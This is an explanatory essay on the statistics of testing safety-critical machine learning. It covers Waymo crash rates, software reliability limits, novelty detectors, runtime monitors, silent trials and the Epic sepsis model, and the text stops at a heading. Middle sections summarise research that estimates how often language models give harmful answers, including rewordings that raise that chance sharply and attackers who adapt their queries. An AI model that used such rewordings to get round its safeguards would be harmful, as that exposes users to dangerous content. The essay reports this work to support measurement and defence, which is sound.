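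Ten years later, there are enough miles to measure injuries as well as crashes. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports about 271 million miles without a human driver in five US areas up to June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than it would expect from human drivers. That is 55 fewer, which implies about three crashes instead of 58. These are the company's own figures, and they depend on its estimate of what human drivers would have done on the same streets.

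The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, independently studied about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS reported that the cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The researchers had to judge which of Waymo's crashes a human driver would have reported to the police, because people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

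Deaths remain too rare to measure, since human drivers would have had only about three over the 271 million miles Waymo has driven. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. According to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, US crash reports for June 2025 to May 2026 include one death. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and was hit by another vehicle. Even if this were the only death in the 271 million miles, the upper limit on Waymo's death rate would be about 1.75 per 100 million miles, above the human rate of 1.09.

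### Failure rates too low to demonstrate by testing

Some systems are required to be much safer than human drivers. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that certain safety-critical systems had to fail less than once in a billion hours. Ruling out a higher rate would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need about 340 years.

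In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) examined two ways around this problem. One is a reliability growth model, which fits a curve to the lengthening gaps between failures as programmers fix faults, then extends the curve. They concluded that such models still require too much testing.

The other is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that one can still work when another fails. Suppose two versions each fail in one hour in 100,000. If their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours. But if both teams misread the same sentence of the specification, and the second version also fails in one of every hundred hours in which the first does, they fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often. Testing each version separately would not reveal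 the difference. The teams would have to test the pair together for billions of hours, which is what they were trying to avoid. Butler and Finelli therefore rejected the assumption of independence, because nobody could verify it at such low failure rates.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, similarly concluded that engineers might sometimes build software that meets such a requirement but would usually be unable to demonstrate it. Their argument is about the evidence for reliability, so a program that has never failed may still be as reliable as its makers hope.

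### Adding other kinds of evidence

Engineers usually know something about a system before testing it. They may have inspected the code, proved parts of it correct, or used similar programs for years. With Bayesian methods, they can express this knowledge as a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and then update it with the test results.

The prior matters a great deal. Suppose the engineers start by treating every failure rate as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, Bayes' rule makes the probability density of a failure rate λ equal to t × e^(−λt). The chance of surviving another s hours is then

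∫ t × e^(−λt) × e^(−λs) dλ = t / (t + s).

A system that has run for a year without failing has a 50% chance of surviving the next year and a 9% chance of surviving the next ten. Bayesian arithmetic alone therefore does not solve the problem Butler and Finelli described.

A stronger prior helps. Suppose inspection and proof convince the engineers that a program has a 90% chance of containing no faults at all. If it does contain one, they don't know its failure rate p. After n trials without a failure, the probability of a failure on the next trial is

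0.1 × p × (1 − p)^n / (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − p)^n).

If a fault had a high probability p of causing a failure in each trial, the tests would probably have revealed it, and if p is low, the fault rarely matters. The worst case is therefore in between, near p = 1/n, where n is the number of trials. After 30,000 successful trials, this worst case gives a failure probability of about 1.3 in a million for the next trial. Testing alone gives a 95% upper limit of 100 in a million, although the two figures are not quite comparable because one is a limit and the other is a probability for the next trial.

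Much of this improvement comes from the engineers' starting assumption of a 90% chance that the program is free of faults. If they start with 50% instead, the worst case rises to about 9 in a million. To justify 90% from experience, they would need a record of similar programs and some way of knowing which were free of faults. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble actual use and that someone would notice a failure. It doesn't help with a system already known to be imperfect, such as a leak alarm that has missed three leaks.

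The engineers could instead pair the learned alarm with a program simple enough to check completely. For any leak, the chance that both fail is at most the chance that the alarm fails times the chance that the simple program has any fault. If these are 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, the pair misses at most one leak in 1,000. Multiplying is easier to justify here than for two versions of a program, because whether the simple program has a fault does not depend on which leak occurs. But "fault" has to include mistakes in the specification. A program that correctly compares the oil entering a pipe with the liquid leaving it would still miss thieves who replace the oil with water.

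How far these methods can go remains a matter of judgement. Littlewood writes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be scientifically justified. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can put a number on reliability in at least one useful case, but probably not in all. Ashmore also argues that engineers who merely follow a standard miss chances to reduce risk.

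### What distribution shift does to the limit

Software does not wear out, and many programs always give the same output for the same input. Such a program has a failure rate only because its inputs vary, so the rate describes the program together with a particular stream of inputs.

Suppose tests show that the failure rate on familiar cases is at most b, and a share e of future cases will be of a kind nobody has tested. In the worst case, the system fails on all of those. The overall failure rate can then be as high as

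(1 − e) × b + e.

After 30,000 trials without a failure, b is 0.01%. If 1% of future cases are of an untested kind, the limit rises to 1.01%, about a hundred times as high. Running 3 million trials instead would lower it only to 1.0001%.

Waymo's long record on city streets similarly did not show how well its cars would handle construction sites on freeways. In May 2026 the company paused its freeway service to improve how its cars handle these sites, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. US crash data contained no Waymo incidents in Phoenix related to freeway construction.

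The leak alarm missed 3 of 35 leaks, or 8.6%. The usual 95% interval for its miss rate, which leaves 2.5% on each side, runs from about 2% to 23%. (A one-sided limit, like those above, would be 21%.) The Good-Turing estimate suggested that 20% of future leaks will have a cause not yet on record. If the alarm misses all of those, the worst case is

0.8 × 23% + 20% ≈ 38%.

The 23% is a limit, but the 20% is only a best estimate, so the combined figure is not a true 95% limit. If 40% of future leaks had new causes, the worst case would be 54%. More tests of familiar leaks wouldn't help much, because even if the alarm caught thousands of them without a miss, the worst case would not fall below 20%. To lower it further, the engineers would need evidence about leaks with new causes.

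The tests already give a little evidence about leaks with new causes. Seven of the leaks each had a unique cause, so when one was held out, the model had never seen its cause. The alarm missed only three leaks in total, so it caught at least four of these seven. It therefore seems unlikely to miss every leak with a new cause on the old pipelines. But seven leaks is a small sample, and it gives no information about causes that only the third pipeline can have, such as anchor strikes.

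### Giving more weight to relevant test cases

If the new pipeline will have the same kinds of leak in different proportions, the engineers can adjust the test result. Suppose 25 of the recorded leaks happened in mild weather and 10 in freezing weather. The alarm missed one of the first group (4%) and two of the second (20%). The engineers expect 60% of leaks on the third pipeline to happen in freezing weather, so they estimate its miss rate as

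0.4 × 4% + 0.6 × 20% = 13.6%.

Statisticians use this same reweighting to correct for covariate shift. Freezing-weather leaks make up 60% of the expected leaks but only 29% of the tests, so each counts 60/29, or 2.1, times, and each mild-weather leak counts 0.56 times. The adjusted estimate depends heavily on the ten freezing-weather leaks and is about as precise as one from 24 equally weighted leaks.

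In using these weights, the engineers assume that the alarm will do as well on freezing-weather leaks on the new line as on the old lines. The records contain no leaks below −10 °C, so the weight for such a leak would be its future frequency divided by zero. The engineers could give extra weight to leaks at −9 °C instead, but they would be assuming that the alarm behaves the same way at −20 °C.

Reweighting is more powerful when testers can choose where the cases come from. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used reweighting to measure how often a language model gives a harmful answer to a given query. Answers to the same query vary because the model generates its words partly at random. When the researchers took only the most likely answer to each of 313 harmful queries, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them.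 When they sampled 10,000 answers to each query, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

To avoid drawing so many samples, they made an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activations, then sampled from that. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives answer x, and q(x) the probability that the unsafe version does. If h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k samples is

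(1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x) / q(x).

Suppose half of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to give each of those harmful answers. The original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is then (250/5,000)/500, or 1 in 10,000. With 500 harmless answers from the original model, the rule of three could only have shown that the rate was below 0.6%. Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They judged harmfulness with a second model, which can make mistakes.

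The method requires q(x) to be above zero wherever p(x) is, because an answer that the unsafe version can't give will never appear in the sample. Angell and colleagues could guarantee this by mixing the original model into the unsafe one. A pipeline company can't do the same, because it has no list of future leaks and their probabilities.

Each estimate also applies only to the exact wording of the query. The researchers had another model write 25 rewordings of each query that were not designed to defeat the safeguards. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 1 in 8 million with the original wording to 28% with the worst rewording.

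### Extrapolating to rarer cases

A developer who has tested a thousand queries may want to know what to expect from the worst of 100,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to forecast this from the most dangerous queries in a small test. For each query they measured the probability p of a harmful answer, even when it was far too small for such an answer to appear in a few samples. They then converted it to a score,

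ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, shows that for many distributions the most extreme scores follow a simple pattern. If Q(n) is the score that one query in n exceeds, then for large n

ln(1/n) = a × Q(n) + b,

where a and b are constants. The researchers estimated these by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores, then extended the line to larger n.

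In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent of the risk by the same proportion. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. It should shrink by a third each time, to about 2.7 for 10,000 queries and about 1.8 for 100,000. The forecast for the riskiest query in 100,000 is therefore about a 1 in 60 chance, although no query in the test was riskier than 1 in 10,000.

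Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against sets of 10,000 to 90,000. Of the forecasts of the highest risk in each set, 72% were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 86% were when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. The average error across all settings was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the risk, which is more dangerous than overestimating it, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method.

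Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate directly. In a smaller experiment, the researchers counted any answer that contained a key piece of dangerous information. Three times out of four, they correctly predicted whether the highest risk would exceed 50%. All the models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

The forecast can be wrong if the test is too small to include the extreme part of the distribution, or if the ten highest scores are unusual by chance. It also assumes that future queries come from the same source as the test queries. That was true in these experiments because Jones and colleagues drew both from the same generated set, but they acknowledge that attackers may change their queries in response to the model. Angell and colleagues also made accurate forecasts for unseen queries, but they split the rewordings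 at random, so most of the "unseen" queries were probably rewordings of questions already in the test.

Suppose one query in 50,000 uses a trick that always works. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of including none of these, in which case the line is fitted only to ordinary queries. About two of the next 100,000 queries will use the trick, so the forecast will be too low no matter how well the line fits the test data.

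The company could use the same method to decide where to set its alarm threshold. The highest scores among its 350,000 leak-free hours would suggest how often an ordinary hour might exceed a higher threshold. Extrapolating from the lowest-scoring leaks to estimate how often the alarm will miss one is much riskier, because the ten lowest scores would be nearly a third of the 35 leaks on record. The pattern may also not hold for a rupture that drives a gauge to the bottom of its range. If none of the 35 leaks was a theft, a line through their scores gives no information about how the alarm would respond to one.

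## Testing whether the system notices that an input is unfamiliar

A monitoring system doesn't have to judge every new case correctly if it can recognise which cases are new and hand them to a person or a simpler program. A novelty detector flags inputs unlike the training data so that the main system can abstain. In the worst case above, the leak alarm missed 38% of leaks, because it missed every leak with a new cause. If a novelty detector flagged half of those leaks, and controllers then found each one, the worst-case miss rate would fall to about 28%. The engineers have to measure how many such leaks the detector would flag, and how many ordinary hours it would also flag.

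### Four ways to detect unfamiliar inputs

The simplest detector uses the model's own confidence. A classifier calculates a score z_c for each label c and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

p_c = e^(z_c) / Σ e^(z_k),

where the sum runs over all labels. The detector flags an input if the largest probability is below a threshold. If the leak alarm gives "no leak" a score of 4 and "leak" a score of 0, the largest probability is 98%. With scores of 0.4 and 0 it is only 60%, and a detector with a threshold of 90% would flag the hour.

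These probabilities only compare the known labels with one another. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, explain that a network trained only to tell cats from dogs may label an aeroplane with high confidence if it has a feature that separates the two animals. They tested 14 image classifiers, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, confidence scores of this kind also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images. Familiar images can have low confidence too, for example when a photograph contains several objects and more than one label is right.

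A second method measures how far an input lies from the training data inside the model. The inner layers of a network turn each input x into a list of numbers, or features, f(x). From the training data, engineers calculate the average features μ_c for each label, and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and which ones vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance is

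D² = min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

With a single feature and label, D is the number of standard deviations from the average. With several features, D also accounts for unusual combinations. Suppose one feature follows pump speed and another follows flow, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above average in a given hour, D is 2.1. If pump speed is two above and flow is two below, D is 8.9.

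The weakness is that training rewards a network only for learning features that help it tell its own labels apart. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used this distance to detect dogs. The AUC was 0.537, where guessing gives 0.5, because the features of dogs and cats overlapped heavily. In larger networks, irrelevant features also obscured useful ones. Keeping only the most useful features raised the AUC by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, the researchers needed examples of the novelty to choose those features, and features that suited one kind of novelty made detection of other kinds worse.

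A third method compares several models. The company already has ten versions of its alarm, trained with different seeds, and could flag the hours on which they disagree. If version m gives a leak the probability p_m, and p̄ is the average over all M versions, a common measure of disagreement is

H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(p_m), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H is the entropy, which is 1 when the probability is 50% and 0 when the answer is certain. If two versions both give 50%, the disagreement is 1 − 1 = 0, because they agree that the hour is ambiguous. If one gives 99% and the other 1%, the disagreement is 1 − 0.08 = 0.92. But versions that share a shortcut will agree on the wrong answer. Li and colleagues also point out that more training data makes the possible models more alike, so their disagreement shrinks even though unfamiliar inputs are as common as before.

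The fourth method checks the output against physics or logic. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, mention checks on programs that locate objects in video, such as whether an object vanishes from one frame to the next. On the pipeline, the engineers could calculate each hour

r = oil entering − oil leaving − increase in oil stored in the line.

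If the alarm reports no leak while r is well above the meters' error, something is wrong with the alarm, the meters or the pipe. This check needs no examples of unfamiliar inputs, but somebody has to think of it first, and it would still miss thieves who replace oil with water.

### How to test the detector

Testing starts with a written, measurable requirement. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* recommends stating a false alarm rate at a given sensitivity instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". The company might require the detector to flag at least half of unfamiliar leaks early enough for controllers to act, while flagging at most one familiar hour in 500.

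The engineers then need familiar hours that they haven't used to train the alarm or build the detector. A network often fits its training data more closely than new data, so a threshold set on the training hours could flag far too many new ones. They could set aside two years from each pipeline, about 35,000 hours in total, and choose the threshold that 70 of those hours exceed. Whole years are better than scattered hours, because a scattered hour may be almost identical to the hour next to it in the training data. The engineers could use another set of unused years to check that the detector still flags about one familiar hour in 500.

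To measure misses, testers need inputs that are unfamiliar to both the alarm and the detector, which withheld-event tests can provide. They must test a method on different kinds of novelty from those they used to choose or adjust it. Li and colleagues showed why when they trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network later assigned bottles and cans to "anything else", but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. A test on bottles alone would have missed this weakness.

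A flag also has to come early enough for controllers to act on it. If they need 20 minutes to investigate and 10 to stop the pumps, a flag that comes 15 minutes before a spill reaches the sea should count as a miss. The leak alarm scores each hour only after it ends, so most of an hour can pass before anyone sees a flag.

### A good ranking that made a poor alarm

In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) looked inside OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot arm movements, for signs that it was about to fail. They ran it on five simulated tasks, 20 times each. It succeeded in 57 of 100 runs with normal images and in 17 of 100 when a black rectangle covered part of the image.

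Mahato and Ren recorded the activity of one layer of the network at each step. They fitted a probe, a simple formula that converts a weighted sum of the activity values into a probability, to recognise the steps just before a failure. Some monitors of language models also use probes. Within the failed runs, the best probe ranked the last 15 steps before failure above earlier ones with an AUC of 0.972. They compared this with a method that measured how much the robot's chosen movement varied when they shifted the image slightly, which had an AUC of 0.496, no better than guessing.

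They then turned the probe into an alarm by setting a threshold that 5% of steps in normal runs exceeded. Two scores in a row above the threshold set off a warning. Warnings were active for only 2.63% of the steps in normal runs, but these runs lasted several hundred steps, and the alarm went off an average of 3.32 times in each. Some of the warnings may have been justified, since 43 of the 100 normal runs failed when nothing intervened. But a run can fail only once, so most of the warnings were probably false.

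A detector can have a high AUC and still raise this many false alarms because AUC doesn't depend on how rare the events are. An AUC of 0.972 means that a randomly chosen ordinary step outranks a randomly chosen dangerous one 2.8% of the time. If a novelty detector on the pipeline had the same AUC, and a year contained one unfamiliar hour, about 245 familiar hours would rank above it on average. Mahato and Ren also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which does depend on rarity. It is roughly the positive predictive value averaged over all levels of sensitivity, and for the same probe it was only 0.352.

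Even the AUC of 0.972 is probably too high for new runs. Mahato and Ren fitted and tested the probe on runs with the same starting positions and random seed, so it may partly have recognised the run. When they tested it on images from a shaking camera, a change it had not been fitted to, the AUC fell to 0.689, and those runs also shared the starting positions. A third change, to the colours, caused no failures, so it gave no information about the probe. Mahato and Ren call their result retrospective and write that a test for actual use would need new starting positions and seeds, a threshold from separate normal runs, and measurements of false alarms, misses and usable warning time.

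### Monitoring a runway detector

Dario and colleagues compared three monitors for a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first checks the operating conditions, using the aircraft's position and angles to confirm that it is on a normal approach. The second checks the input by comparing four properties of the image, such as brightness and the amount of edges, with their ranges in the training images. The third checks whether numbers from the network's last layer fall within the ranges they had when the network was right.

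They tested the monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways absent from training. The network made an error on 20.2% of the images. The table gives percentages of all images. The last column, which is not in the paper, gives the errors a monitor would have rejected by picking the same number of images at random.

| Monitor | Errors rejected | Correct results rejected | Errors rejected by random choice |
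|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.9% | 4.1% |
| Input | 4.1% | 15.0% | 3.9% |
| Inside the network | 4.0% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 8.2% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the three monitors together removed nearly half of the errors, and they conclude that the monitors complement one another. But the input monitor did hardly better than random choice, and only the monitor inside the network clearly beat it. With all three in place, the network was wrong on 17.7% of the images they let through, compared with 20.2% without monitors. Some of the rejections in the first row are legitimate even when the network was right, because the aircraft was outside the conditions the system was designed for. Even so, Dario and colleagues consider the loss of availability too large for a safety-critical system.

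The input monitor was much more useful on damaged images. The researchers added noise, fog, blur or extra brightness at three strengths, without changing the position data, so the monitor of operating conditions couldn't detect the damage. With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images. The input monitor rejected every image, while the monitor inside the network caught errors on only 4.7% of images. But with a medium-strength blur resembling frosted glass, the network was wrong on 38.6% of images and the input monitor caught only 6.0%, presumably because the blur left the four properties within their usual ranges. In the thickest fog, by contrast, the input monitor rejected about 95% of images, although the network was right on 71%.

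An unusual input does not always lead to a wrong answer, so the company should measure both. If the leak alarm works well at 62 bar, a detector that flags every hour with pressure above 60 bar will take up controllers' time without preventing a missed leak.

### When familiar inputs change their meaning

None of these detectors can reveal a concept shift, such as a pressure dip that sometimes meant a leak on the old pipelines but always comes from an open branch valve on the third. Each detector calculates a number from the readings alone, whether it uses the model's confidence, its internal features or the disagreement among ten versions of the model. If every pattern of readings is as common as before, so is every value of that number, and the detector flags as many hours as it used to.

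A sensor on the branch valve would solve this by recording the missing factor, so dips with an open valve would look different from the dips in the records. More training on the same readings can't solve it. Without such a measurement, someone has to find out what happened in a sample of hours and track the alarm's performance over months of use.

### Why no detector works for every kind of novelty

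Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their conference paper of 2022, asked when a training method can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. Let α be the share of unfamiliar inputs in use, R_in the error on familiar inputs and R_out the error on unfamiliar ones. The total error is

(1 − α) × R_in + α × R_out.

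Detection is learnable if a single training method, given enough familiar examples, gets as close as one likes to the lowest error that any available rule could achieve. The same method must do this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs under consideration.

Fang and colleagues prove that no training method can always learn to detect unfamiliar inputs if every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs is allowed, because the two can overlap. Suppose a theft and a quiet hour can produce identical readings. The best rule flags those readings if thefts are common but not if they are rare. Records of familiar hours don't show how common thefts will be, so no training method can choose the right rule in both cases.

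Detection can remain unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Any finite record leaves gaps between the recorded readings, and a new reading in one of these gaps might come from a theft or from an ordinary hour unlike any recorded before. Fang and colleagues show that, without overlap, standard fully connected neural networks can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital gauges meet this condition, but it hardly helps. One gauge with 1,000 possible values, read once a minute, can produce 10^180 different hours, and the company has records of only 350,000.

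Detection becomes possible when engineers can restrict what the unfamiliar inputs may look like. Fang and colleagues give an exact condition for the case where inputs are bounded and there are only finitely many possible distributions of familiar inputs. For each familiar distribution, a single rule must be close to the best on that distribution and on every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany it. For example, a threshold on r would meet this condition if every new kind of leak raised r above any level it reaches in ordinary hours. Images that differ clearly from the training images in both content and style are another favourable case. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect a detector that works everywhere.

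The theorems rule out a general guarantee, though they don't prove that a particular detector will miss a particular theft. Relying on a detector tested only on known novelties therefore requires assuming that future novelties will resemble the tested ones. Even with that assumption, the engineers should count kinds of novelty, not hours. If the detector catches all ten kinds they withheld, and those ten were a random sample of the kinds to come, the 95% upper limit on the share of kinds it misses is 26%, even if they simulated a thousand examples of each kind.

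### What happens after the handover

A flag is useful only if the fallback can do something that the main system can't. Controllers who have only the same gauge readings as the alarm may be unable to interpret them. They need another source of information, such as a second set of sensors or a crew that can inspect the line, or a safe action they can take without understanding the problem. A pipeline company can stop the pumps, but a pilot who is landing can abandon the approach only with enough height and time left.

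Some machines can't wait for a person to intervene, so they need an automatic fallback. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) tested one on a robot arm that learns by trial and error to plug in a USB connector. A second network estimates the risk of each proposed movement and how well its training data support that estimate. If the risk is too high or the support too weak, a recovery program moves the arm back to a safer position. Shithil and Liu trained this program in advance on 200 demonstrations in which people steered the arm away from a failure. They set the risk and support thresholds using a separate set of 50 successful and 50 failed runs.

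The arm had an average of 15 unsafe events in three hours of training, compared with 32 when only the estimated risk could trigger recovery. Weak support in the data was evidently a useful warning sign in addition to estimated risk. But when the researchers added distracting objects and changed the cable layout, the second network detected only 57% of unsafe runs, down from 82%. Control could also switch repeatedly between the two programs early in training. The recovery program learned from known kinds of near-failure, so it may be no better prepared for a new kind than the program it replaces.

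A human fallback can handle only a limited number of cases. If the novelty detector rejected one familiar hour in 500, it would send controllers about 18 needless referrals a year from the third pipeline, on top of roughly 88 false leak alarms. If it rejected the same share of cases as the three landing monitors combined, about 41%, it would send about ten referrals a day. At three hours each, these would take about 29 hours of work a day, so a single controller on duty around the clock would fall further behind every day. Controllers would then have to dismiss most referrals after a glance, or shut down the line so often that the company might switch the detector off.

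Suppose the detector flags half of the leaks with new causes, and controllers with enough time find 80% of those. The worst-case miss rate is then

0.8 × 23% + 20% × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 30%.

If overworked controllers find only 20%, the share of leaks missed is about 36%, barely below the 38% without a detector. It could exceed 38% if the leak alarm goes silent whenever the novelty detector flags an hour, because the controllers would then miss some familiar leaks that the alarm would have caught. The company should therefore let both the alarm and the detector sound, and test the detector with the people who will answer it, at the number of referrals they will receive.

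## Testing in the place of use, before and after people rely on the system

Records and simulators can't show everything that will happen when the alarm runs on the third pipeline. A gauge there may report in different units, readings from a remote pumping station may arrive late, and controllers may be too busy to answer. The company can look for such problems in stages and decide after each stage whether to rely on the alarm more.

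| Stage | What it can reveal for the first time | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Local data check | Wrong units, missing readings, clocks that disagree | Connect the model or repair the data first |
| Silent trial | False alarm rate on this line, delays in live data | Show the alarms to controllers, change the threshold or stop |
| Limited use, with the old leak checks still running | How controllers respond and how long they need | Extend to every shift or return to silent running |
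| Full use | Workload at nights and weekends, effects on other systems | Keep or retire the old checks |
| Continued measurement | Slow changes, and performance on real leaks | Keep, adjust or withdraw the alarm |
| Retest after any change | Faults that a new gauge or software version introduces | Approve the change or undo it |

### From a data check to full use

The data check needs only a few weeks of readings. If the gauges on the third pipeline report pounds per square inch, an ordinary pressure of 60 bar appears as 870, far above anything in the training data. If the clock on the outlet meter runs five minutes fast, every rise in flow will seem to reach the inlet first and will briefly look like a leak.

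Delays are harder to find in old records, because a database usually stores a reading under the time it was measured, even if it arrived forty minutes later. When engineers test a model on these records, it has every reading for the hour it is scoring, but on live data it may have to score that hour before some readings arrive.

A silent trial exposes this problem. The alarm runs on live data from the third pipeline, but nobody sees or acts on its output. Most published experience comes from medicine, although *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* finds that researchers have paid less attention to this phase than to laboratory development or formal clinical studies. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends that developers freeze the model, then use the silent phase to measure delays, missing data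 and how often patients fall outside the model's coverage. For the leak alarm, the last measure would be the share of hours in which it displays "not covered".

*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a typical silent trial. For six months, covering 1,052 admissions, a children's hospital ran a model that predicts how long patients will stay and stored its predictions where clinicians couldn't see them. Hospitals have no common rules for silent trials, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development* notes that the terms and reporting also vary. Melissa McCradden, who leads a project to write guidance, would like the trials to become mandatory, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

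Nobody sees the output during a silent trial, so the trial can't show how people will respond to it. *From Algorithm to Bedside* lists two common problems in hospitals: alarm fatigue, in which staff stop responding to frequent alarms, and automation bias, in which they defer to the system even when their own judgement would have been right.

Automation bias is particularly dangerous with unfamiliar events. Suppose a new kind of leak appears, and controllers on their own would notice 60% of these leaks in time, while the alarm catches only 30%. If the controllers keep watching as carefully as before, and they and the alarm miss leaks independently, together they catch 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 72%. If the controllers stop watching whenever the alarm is silent, the company catches 30%, half as many as it would without the alarm.

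The company can measure this during limited use. It might start with one shift, keep its old leak checks running, and record how long each alarm takes to investigate and what other work the controllers put off. A few unannounced staged leaks would show whether controllers still notice a leak when the alarm stays silent. Full use adds the night shift and perhaps a connection to the automatic shutdown. Closing a valve quickly sends a pressure wave down the line, which the alarm on the next section might treat as a second leak. Tests of each section's alarm on its own could miss this.

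### How long a silent trial has to run

A silent trial of reasonable length on a single pipeline can't measure an alarm's sensitivity. At one leak in 10,000 hours, it would take 300,000 hours, or about 34 years, to observe 30 leaks. Even then, if the alarm caught 27 of them, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would run from 73% to 98%.

With 30 similar pipelines, the company would expect 30 leaks in about 14 months. But the result would be an average over all 30 pipelines, and the third might have contributed one leak or none. If only that pipeline crosses a harbour, the average may not represent it well.

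Crews can also stage leaks by opening a valve. If the alarm caught 30 staged leaks in a row, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate would be about 10%, provided real leaks resemble the staged ones. They may not, because an anchor can hit the pipe anywhere and in any weather, while a crew can stage leaks only at valves and will prefer a calm day. Crews should therefore vary the place, size and time of day of the leaks as much as they safely can.

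Third, the company could limit its claim to false alarms. It should expect about 22 of them over three months, and that number would give a 95% interval of roughly 0.6% to 1.5% for the false alarm rate. A trial from June to August would include no freezing weather. A full-year trial would be better because it would include one winter and narrow the interval to about 0.8% to 1.2%. Both intervals assume that false alarms occur independently. The company could then claim to know the false alarm rate on this line, but its evidence about sensitivity would still come from the older pipelines and from staged leaks.

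Someone also has to find out what really happened during the trial. If a slow leak goes unnoticed, the lack of an alarm will be counted as correct. Inspecting the whole line at the end would catch some of these mistakes.

### The Epic sepsis alarm

Hospitals have often installed sepsis alarms without testing them locally. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US company that makes medical records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

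In 2021, University of Michigan researchers led by Andrew Wong published an independent test of a sepsis alert model, covering 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%). The model raised an alert in 18% of all stays, yet missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (a sensitivity of 33%). Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It also added little to what doctors already knew, since only 183 of the sepsis patients (7%) were people whom the model flagged and doctors had not treated in time.

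The Michigan researchers measured an AUC of 0.63 for the Epic Sepsis Model, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to how Epic had defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to official US criteria and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had already acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was not the clinically meaningful one. Epic disputed the study, Jercich reported at the time in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

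*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) later tested the same version on 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in 2023. The model raised an alert at some point for 41% of the patients with sepsis, but its sensitivity within a six-hour window was only 14.7%.

### The second version

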